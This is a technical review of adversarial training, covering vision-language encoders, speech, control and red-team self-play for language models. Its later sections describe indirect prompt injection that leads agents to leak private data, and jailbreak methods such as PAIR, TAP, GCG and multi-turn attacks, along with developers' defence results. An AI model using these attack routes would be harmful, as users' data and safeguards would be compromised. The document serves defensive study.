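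Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if two image vectors differ by a distance d, their cosines with any caption differ by at most 2d divided by the longer vector's length. In the example, the cosine for dog is 0.2 higher than the cosine for cat. If no allowed change moves the vector by more than 0.04, each cosine moves by at most 0.08, so the gap shrinks by at most 0.16 and the prediction is still dog. A small enough FARE loss would therefore guarantee that the prediction stays the same for any set of captions, if PGD had found the true maximum.

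Both methods used ten PGD steps and two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. The table gives zero-shot accuracy averaged over 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The limit beside each name is the one used in training.

| Encoder | Clean (%) | Attack at 2/255 (%) | Attack at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
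| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE was clearly better than TeCoA only on clean images. Its robustness was similar to TeCoA's, but 6.5 points lower at 4/255 with the smaller training limit. On ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA had used in training, TeCoA was more robust at both training limits.

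### Putting the robust encoder into a larger model

FARE keeps the encoder's output close to the original, so one can put the new encoder into LLaVA without changing the projection layer or the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with encoders trained by both methods. Their attack searched for pixel changes that raised the loss of the whole model, whereas the attacks used in training had targeted only the encoder. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and took questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures.

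| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

The encoder's robustness carries over to captions and questions that were not used in its training. It is far from complete, and under attack at 4/255 the best caption score is about a third of the original model's clean score. The robust encoders also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that were not in the picture.

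They protected better against an attacker who wants the model to produce one exact sentence, such as a link to a fraudulent website. This is a much harder task than causing any wrong caption. With 10,000 search steps per image, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder and in none against either encoder trained at 4/255.

The results on jailbreaks are more limited. With its original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests when the accompanying image was unaltered, 24 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255, and 36 when the limit was 64/255. With FARE, the counts were 13, 15 and 23. FARE therefore mostly prevents the extra compliance caused by moderate perturbations, but it cannot stop the language model from answering a harmful request that arrives as text. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may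 overstate robustness.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add captions back to FARE's loss in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. The loss still penalises distance from the original vector, but it also pulls the attacked image towards its own descriptive caption and away from the most similar other caption in the batch. They report better robustness than earlier methods on classification, captioning and question answering.

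### Adversarial training from the start

Fine-tuning on ImageNet uses very little of the variety in CLIP's original data. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead used adversarial training throughout CLIP's pre-training, on about a billion image-text pairs from the web. The adversary changes the images so that they match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to match the changed images to the correct ones. To save computation, training began with small images and two PGD steps and ended with larger images and four steps.

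The resulting model, ΔCLIP, classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. TeCoA reached 74.9% and 42.5%, and FARE 70.8% and 35.4%. ΔCLIP's gain is more impressive because, unlike TeCoA, it had not trained on ImageNet labels. But ΔCLIP also used a larger network, higher-resolution inputs, different data and an extra captioning loss, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from adversarial pre-training. The result agrees with the finding on CIFAR-10 that robust learning benefits from much more data.

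Wang, Xie and colleagues then trained LLaVA itself against perturbed images. They used the usual language-model loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, and the adversary changed the pixels to raise it. This training made the LLaVA built on ΔCLIP more robust, but it completely broke the one with the ordinary CLIP encoder.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found much the same. With an ordinary encoder, adversarial training of the whole model lowered both clean and attacked performance. With a robust encoder, it raised captioning scores by 1.9 CIDEr points and question-answering accuracy by 4.3% under strong attacks. This may be because the training adjusts the projection layer and the language model. If the encoder turns a perturbed photograph of a dog into the vectors of a cat, these later layers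 have no information left to recover the dog.

Malik and colleagues also argue that FARE's main convenience limits its robustness, because the new encoder has to match one that was never robust. They dropped this constraint and trained LLaVA in the ordinary way around encoders that had already gone through large-scale adversarial training on images and captions. Compared with swapping in an encoder such as FARE's, this added 28 CIDEr points and 11.7% in question accuracy under attack. These gains combine the effects of a better encoder and of retraining the rest of the model. Still, they are much larger than the gain from adversarial training of the full model, so most of the benefit seems to come from the encoder's training before the language model is attached.

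Robust models can also fail when an attack changes what the image shows. Wang, Xie and colleagues noticed that attacks on their adversarially trained LLaVA tended to write words into the picture, though the search was not designed to do so. This resembles the attacked CIFAR-10 images in which people saw an object of the wrong class. Once an image contains readable text, the original answer may no longer be the only reasonable one.

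### Perturbing both modalities

TeCoA and FARE leave CLIP's text encoder unprotected. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder too, and proposes a similar loss for text.

An earlier method, VILLA, perturbed both inputs but aimed at accuracy on clean data. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, applied it to UNITER, a model that takes word embeddings and vectors describing regions of an image. VILLA perturbs one of the two at a time and leaves the other clean. Its loss has three parts:

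- the cross-entropy on clean inputs;
- the cross-entropy under the worst image change, plus that under the worst text change;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in both directions, between the clean and perturbed predictions, again at its worst for each modality.

The inner search is the same as in FreeLB. For images, it changes the output of a fixed object detector instead of the pixels, so the changed output need not correspond to any real picture.

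VILLA raised the large model's accuracy on visual questions from 74.02% to 74.87%, and on a harder test of commonsense reasoning about pictures from 62.8% to 65.7%. Perturbing both text and images was hardly better than perturbing only one. On visual questions, the base model scored 72.70% with ordinary training, 73.50% with text perturbations alone, 73.50% with image perturbations alone and 73.59% with both.

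Small changes to image vectors raised clean accuracy as much as changes to words did, so the usual loss of clean accuracy on images probably does not come from the modality itself. Some of VILLA's gain could come from extra computation, because Gan and colleagues matched the number of training steps, and each adversarial step takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### Speech recognition

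A recording is a waveform, a list of numbers giving the air pressure at each moment. Many recognisers first convert it into a spectrum, which lists the energy in each frequency band over short overlapping windows. An adversary can search for changes to either, but only changes to the waveform are certain to give a playable sound. Because the windows overlap, altering one alone can produce a spectrum that no recording has, just as altering a word embedding can produce one that matches no word.

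In speech recognition, the label is a transcript that doesn't mark when each letter occurs in the recording. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this by adding up the probabilities of every alignment that gives the right transcript after merging repeated letters and dropping blanks. For example, if a clip has two time steps, the transcript is "a", and the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and a blank 0.4 at each step, three alignments produce the transcript: "a" twice, "a" then blank, and blank then "a". Their probabilities sum to 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84, so the loss is −ln 0.84 = 0.17. If an attack moves half of the probability of "a" to "o" at both steps, the sum falls to 0.33 and the loss rises to 1.11.

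*Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (2023) uses this loss in the usual min-max objective, limits the norm of the change to the speech signal, and uses PGD for the inner maximisation. The objective differs from the image version only in its loss and data.

Such attacks greatly increase the errors of an undefended speech recogniser. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On 100 recordings, the rate rose from 12.7% without an attack to 93.7% under PGD with a limit of 0.005 per value. With a limit of 0.01 it reached 113.5%, which is possible because added words count as errors.

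A fixed limit on the change to each waveform value is a poor measure of what people hear. Suppose values run from −1 to 1 and the limit is 0.005. In loud speech, with values near 0.5, a change of that size is a hundredth of the signal and is easy to miss. In a pause, with values near 0.0005, it is ten times the background level. A limit based on audibility would allow larger changes where louder sound masks them and almost none in silence. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested a recogniser against an attack designed to be imperceptible. They defended it by adding noise to the audio or resynthesising the speech with a network before recognition, rather than by adversarial training.

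The evidence that adversarial training helps speech recognisers is fairly thin. In *MIXPGD* (2023), Huq, Zhang and Hu combine adversarial examples built with and without transcripts. They report a word error rate 4.1% better than the best earlier defence's when the attacker has full access to the model.

*Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) compared training a recogniser with and without adversarial examples, and measured how well it handled natural distortion in Aurora-4, a collection of speech recorded under different conditions. Adding adversarial examples reduced the average word error rate from 11.05% to 9.49%. Most of the gain came on recordings with both background noise and a distorted channel, where the rate fell from 18.11% to 14.75%. On the easiest test set, it rose slightly, from 3.21% to 3.51%. The adversarial examples therefore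 acted as a regulariser, much as they did for text encoders, and the results provide little evidence about resistance to deliberate attacks.

### Control

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, usually a neural network with weights θ, sets the probability of each action. An adversary may change what the agent observes or what its actions do. If it can add δₜ to the action aₜ at each of T steps, the robust objective is

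max over θ of min over δ₁, …, δ_T ∈ S of E [ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ + δₜ) ]

where r is the reward and the next state depends on sₜ and aₜ + δₜ. The maximum and minimum have changed places because the agent wants a high reward instead of a low loss.

The adversary cannot choose its changes separately, because each one alters the states that follow. Suppose it attacks a spacecraft that is trying to land. On the first step it can waste fuel, which lowers the reward by 1 point immediately, or tilt the craft, which has no immediate effect on the reward but leads to a crash that lowers it by 100 points. A search based only on the current reward will choose to waste fuel. With two options at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ sequences, so an exhaustive search is impossible.

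Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, tried a step-by-step search on Lunar Lander, a simple simulated landing task. The agent controls the main engine and the side engines with two numbers between −1 and 1, and the adversary can change them by a total of up to 1. This is large enough to turn off the main engine, for example by moving its setting from 0.5 to −0.5.

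The adversary cannot follow the gradient of the reward, because it does not know the reward function. It uses the policy instead, on the assumption that an action the trained agent considers unlikely is a bad one:

1. Sample an action from the policy.
2. Take gradient steps that make the action less likely under the policy, and continue until it stops changing.
3. Project the total change back to the allowed size, carry out the altered action and record the reward.
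4. After enough steps, update the policy with a standard reinforcement learning method.

The table shows average rewards. A reward above 2.5 means the craft landed and turned off its engines, and one below 1 means it crashed or flew away.

| Limit on the change | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | Trained agent, no attack | Trained agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 2.21 | 0.74 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
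| Euclidean length | 2.21 | 0.60 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

Adversarial training protected the agent from this attack. The Euclidean limit was harder to train against, as expected, because it allows every change the other limit allows and more.

But both trained agents scored higher under attack than without it. A true worst-case attack could never raise the score, since the adversary can always choose a perturbation of zero. The search was therefore not finding the worst perturbations, or even ones that were harmful on average, and a better adversary might still defeat these agents. Tan and colleagues suggest that the perturbations helped the agent explore during training. That could explain a better policy, but not why the same policy scores higher under attack. The agent may have adapted to the perturbations it was trained with.

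Perturbing observations changes the craft's reading but not its true position. An agent that is 5 metres up but reads 10 may brake too late, which worsens its next true state. The adversary can follow the gradient of the policy with respect to its input, so the search is closer to the one for images, although it still has to account for later steps. Tan and colleagues credit Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) and Mandlekar and colleagues with showing that such training can produce agents that cope with changes in their environment. Pinto and colleagues accounted for later steps more directly by training a second agent as the adversary, which can learn to give up a little effect now for a larger effect later.

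Robot models that take camera images and written instructions combine these problems. An attacker can change the image or the instruction, and every mistaken movement changes the next image. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) addresses robustness to perturbations in more than one modality. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) warns that making these models robust to lighting can leave them insensitive to colour, which matters if the instruction is to pick up the red block. The perturbation set must not include changes that remove information the task needs, as in the grey image that no classifier can label.

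### Reusing the algorithm or only the formula

TeCoA and FARE provide the strongest evidence that the algorithm itself transfers. Both use PGD unchanged, and the resulting encoders remained robust in a larger model under an attack different from the one used in training. However, the inputs were still images perturbed within a per-pixel limit, so these experiments show that the training loop works with a new loss more than with a new kind of input. Speech is a better test of a new input because PGD runs on the sound signal with only the loss changed, but the measured gains against attacks are smaller and less well established. VILLA moved FreeLB's search from words to image vectors almost unchanged, and the gain that transferred was in clean accuracy.

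Adversarial training against action attacks on Lunar Lander shares little with the image version beyond the min-max formula. The inner search lowers the probability of an action while the outer step raises the reward. Because these are different objectives, Danskin's theorem does not justify the update, although Tan and colleagues cite it. The search also treats each time step separately, while the objective covers the whole sequence. The experiment's success is evidence that training with interference can help an agent, but not that PGD finds the worst case in control, as it nearly does for small images.

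## Trained attackers and models in public use

Pinto and colleagues trained a second agent as the adversary in control tasks. For text, the adversary can be a language model that learns to write prompts that make a target model fail, while the target model learns to withstand them. OpenAI now uses this method on publicly available models, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published results from related training.

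### A reward in place of the gradient

Let φ be the attacker's weights and θ the defender's. The attacker reads a seed request s and writes a prompt x. The defender writes an answer y, and a judge, usually a third language model, gives a score L(x, y) that is high when the answer is bad. The objective is

min over θ of max over φ of E [ L(x, y) ]

where the average runs over seeds, prompts and answers. Because words are discrete, the attacker has no input gradient to follow. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of whole prompts instead, using

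E [ (L(x, y) − b) ∇φ log p(x | s) ]

as the gradient for the attacker's weights. Here p(x | s) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and b is the average score. Prompts that score above average become more likely. Suppose the attacker chooses between two prompts with equal probability, and only the first obtains a harmful answer. With scores of 1 and 0, b is 0.5. If the attacker has one adjustable number per prompt and turns these into probabilities with softmax, a step of size 1 raises the first prompt's probability from 0.50 to 0.62.

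A trained attacker keeps what it has learned from earlier attacks, whereas PGD starts each search from scratch. It can write a new attack in one attempt, without the thousands of passes that a token search such as GCG needs. It also needs only the defender's output, so it can attack a system whose gradients are unavailable. The score used to train it can depend on an event many steps later, such as whether an agent sends an email.

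### What a learned search gives up

Unlike PGD, a trained attacker has no stated perturbation set. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to check that each prompt keeps the meaning of its seed, and a prompt that fails this check cannot win against one that passes. It also penalises the attacker for moving far from its original model, which keeps the prompts readable. These limits depend on the judge's judgements and the strength of the penalty, so nobody can list the prompts that the trained defender should resist. Search error therefore has no clear value, as with DAT's unlimited search.

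The attacker may also settle on a few attacks, because using less successful ones lowers its average reward. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and 86.3% of its attacks ended up using one tactic. When the defender trained too, no tactic exceeded 30%, presumably because an attack stops earning rewards once the defender resists it. The choice of reward also matters. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generates rewards automatically, because no single grader covers the variety of attackers' goals.

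Training both the attacker and the defender creates a risk of cycling. An example is the loss θδ from the counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' corollary, which has its solution at θ = δ = 0. If θ and δ are updated in turn with small gradient steps, they circle the solution without approaching it. If they are updated at the same time, they spiral outwards, and with a step size of 0.1 they are 1.6 times as far from the solution after 100 steps. In a language model, cycling would mean that the defender loses its resistance to an old attack while it learns to resist a new one.

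### Self-play compared with fixed attacks

Liu and Jiang's method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker starts from 26,000 seed requests, half of them harmless, and rewrites harmful ones to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. The defender earns rewards for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite rewards, plus one for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. In each role, the model first writes reasoning that it does not see in the other role.

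Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of this game at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its average reward by changing only its own strategy. They assume that a plain refusal earns zero, so the defender can secure zero by always refusing, and its equilibrium reward is at least zero. If some prompt gave the defender less than its equilibrium reward, the attacker would switch to that prompt. The defender's reward is therefore at least zero on every prompt, which they interpret as a safe answer.

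The argument bounds only the average reward on each prompt. Suppose the equilibrium reward is zero and the attacker never uses a certain prompt. The defender could answer it well 60% of the time, for a reward of 1, and harmfully 40% of the time, for a reward of −1. Its average reward would be 0.2, which satisfies the bound. The guarantee also depends on the judge being right and on training reaching an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely.

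As a control, the experiments include a defender trained by reinforcement learning on fixed attacks. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns show how often harmful prompts from fixed collections succeeded. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4o's.

| Training | WildJailbreak (%) | HarmBench (%) | DAN (%) | Harmless answered (%) | Win rate (%) |
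|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks, ordinary data | 50.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, ordinary data | 37.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play alone is the safest, but its win rate falls by 16 points. Adding ordinary conversations restores the win rate but removes much of the safety advantage over fixed attacks. The remaining advantage is 13 points on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds, two points on HarmBench and zero on DAN.

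Attacks that adapt to the model are a harder test. On the version with ordinary data, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but the rate for X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. The training game has one prompt and one answer, so this weakness to multi-turn attacks is plausibly a coverage error.

### Separate attackers and different rewards

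Paulus and colleagues object to making the attacker's and defender's rewards exact opposites, because the attacker could then win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Their method, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. The attacker earns a reward on a harmful seed when the defender complies, and on a harmless seed when it declines. A judge compares two texts instead of scoring each one, because language models compare more reliably than they score, and training makes the preferred text more likely. Copies of both models, with weights that are running averages, generate the prompts and answers.

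The next table shows attack success rates on HarmBench requests, first with a fixed collection of attacks and then with three attacks run on each model. TAP searches a tree of rewritten prompts. The last column gives the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that each model answered.

| Model and training | Fixed attacks (%) | PAIR (%) | TAP (%) | GCG (%) | Harmless answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
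| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 4.7 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 25.0 | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 7.4 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 69.9 |

AdvGame does much better against readable attacks, but not against GCG, which uses token strings that AdvGame's attacker never learns to produce. A major drawback is that the trained Llama model refuses 30% of these harmless prompts.

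The new game explains only part of this lead. With Qwen, one version of AdvGame kept the separate attacker and the new rewards but learned from scores, as Self-RedTeam does. The fixed HarmBench attacks succeeded against it 14.9% of the time, close to the 16.8% for Self-RedTeam, though its lead over Self-RedTeam was larger on WildJailbreak (22.3% against 41.1%). Replacing comparisons with scores in full AdvGame raised the HarmBench rate from 4.7% to 14.1%, and generating text from the current weights instead of the averages raised it to 19.9%. The second result would fit cycling, though Paulus and colleagues suggest only that training overfits to recent changes.

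Training the attacker mattered least. When the attacker was trained only to produce the required format, and not to attack, the attack success rate was 5.1% on HarmBench and 16.6% on WildJailbreak, compared with 4.7% and 8.5% for the full method. Most of the gain over the original model therefore came from reinforcement learning on rewritten prompts with a good judge. Both benchmarks use fixed prompts, so they may understate how much a trained attacker helps against people who adapt their attacks.

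### Training Gemini against hidden instructions

Developers' reports mostly concern prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. A model asked to summarise an inbox could follow instructions in one of the emails and send private data to a stranger. The model has to learn whose instructions to follow. Training it to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem, because sending an email is harmless in itself.

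Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 for this:

1. Generate conversations with varied tools, histories and private data.
2. Run automated attacks on a model, and have another language model write thousands of variations on the successful ones.
3. Produce a correct answer to each by warning the model not to reveal private information, and keep only answers that carry out the user's request and ignore the attacker's.
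4. Fine-tune the model on these answers, and also train it with reinforcement learning, which needs no prepared answers.

The three attackers were search procedures, not models trained to attack. Two used language models to propose and refine text, and the third tried random tokens. The table compares Gemini 2.0, which had no such defence, with Gemini 2.5, using fresh attacks on each. It gives the share of test conversations in which the best single attack text extracted a passport number. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

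| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 (%) | Gemini 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email, proposals and criticism | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email, random tokens | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar, proposals and criticism | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar, random tokens | 98.6 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points (from 89% to 42%). Protection against random tokens carried over to the calendar tool, but protection against TAP barely did.

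Testing Gemini 2.5 with old attacks would have been misleading. Attack texts built for Gemini 2.0 succeeded on 92% of a separate set of prompts with that model, but on 18% with Gemini 2.5. Robustness to old attacks is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can query the new model, just as accuracy under FGSM was weak evidence of accuracy under PGD.

Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in much more than this training, so the table doesn't isolate the training's effect. Shi and colleagues think greater general ability made the reduction smaller, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow the attacker's. They found no noticeable loss of usefulness, and the trained model matched other leading models on a public ranking of chat models.

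### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a trained attacker for an agent that operates a web browser. The attacker can test an attack in a simulator, read how the agent reasoned and acted, and then revise and retest the attack before committing to it. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI trained the agent on attacks that still succeeded and gave the new version to all Atlas users. The post is evidence that the method is used in a public product, but not that it made the product safer, because it gives no attack success rates from before and after the training.

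OpenAI published figures for a successor, GPT-Red, which it announced on 15 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red* (2026). GPT-Red learned by self-play against several different defender models that trained at the same time. Using several defenders should make collapse less likely, because an attack that works on only one of them earns less reward. OpenAI says training GPT-Red took as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs.

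OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol partly on attacks from GPT-Red. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Indirect attacks worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates from a 3 August update: about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones.

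OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that training with this approach continued and that the defence rate against indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The defence rate against direct attacks is 99.99%. These tests use attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker whose approach also shaped the training, so they may overstate resistance to attackers with other styles.

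The evidence on jailbreaks is better designed. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Another test used attackers that adapt over several turns, which were also absent from training and quite different from the attackers used in it. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test, which OpenAI ran without the filters it uses in its products. These results suggest that robustness transfers to new attackers to some extent, though OpenAI chose and built those attackers, and other differences between Astra and its predecessor may have contributed to the improvement.

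### Training compared with other safeguards

Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contain prompt injections, and rewards it for recognising them and declining to comply. At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic published attack success rates for its browser extension with and without other safeguards, such as classifiers that scan everything the model reads. The table gives these rates as percentages. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment.

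| Model | Model alone (%) | With earlier safeguards (%) | With improved safeguards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

Without safeguards, replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5 lowers the attack success rate by 42%, from 13.8% to 8.0%. Keeping Sonnet 4 and adding the improved safeguards lowers it by 86%. Someone who saw only the starting 13.8% and the final 1.4% could credit training with a reduction that came mostly from filters. Training alone does not account for the fall to 8.0% either, since Opus 4.5 is a different model. In August 2025, Anthropic had already lowered an attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% with measures such as better system prompts and blocking some categories of website.

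The Gemini experiments support the same conclusion. With adversarial training alone, TAP had a success rate of 94.6% with the calendar tool. Adding a warning to the prompt of the untrained Gemini 2.0 gave 10.8%, and combining the warning with the trained Gemini 2.5 gave 6.2%. Training still helped slightly, but the warning accounted for most of the reduction. However, the warning forbids the model from revealing any private information, which would inconvenience a user who wants to share some.

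None of these reports compares two copies of one model that differ only in adversarial training. In developers' figures, measured attack success falls when they combine adversarial training with other protections, but how much of the fall is due to the training remains uncertain. Liu and colleagues could run a controlled comparison in hours on a model with 14 billion weights, but it would be expensive for a model at the scale of Opus or Gemini.

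### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts matter here, as they did in the tests of DAT. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would be 38% and 99%. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others, so the single-attempt rate is a poor guide to the success rate after many attempts.

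The same reasoning applies to Astra's 0.21% attack success rate. If attempts within each scenario are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each would succeed in at most 19% of scenarios, and in fewer if the successful attempts are concentrated in some scenarios. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt could do better.

Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that injections against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The safeguards removed only about a quarter of the successes here, far less than in the browser test of Opus 4.5.

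Later models did better on some tests. Gray Swan's rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat had reported that about 31% of attacks on the Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded before safeguards were added, but that figure is comparable only if the Opus 5 test also left them out. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. A real attacker can also look for scenarios unlike those in the sample.
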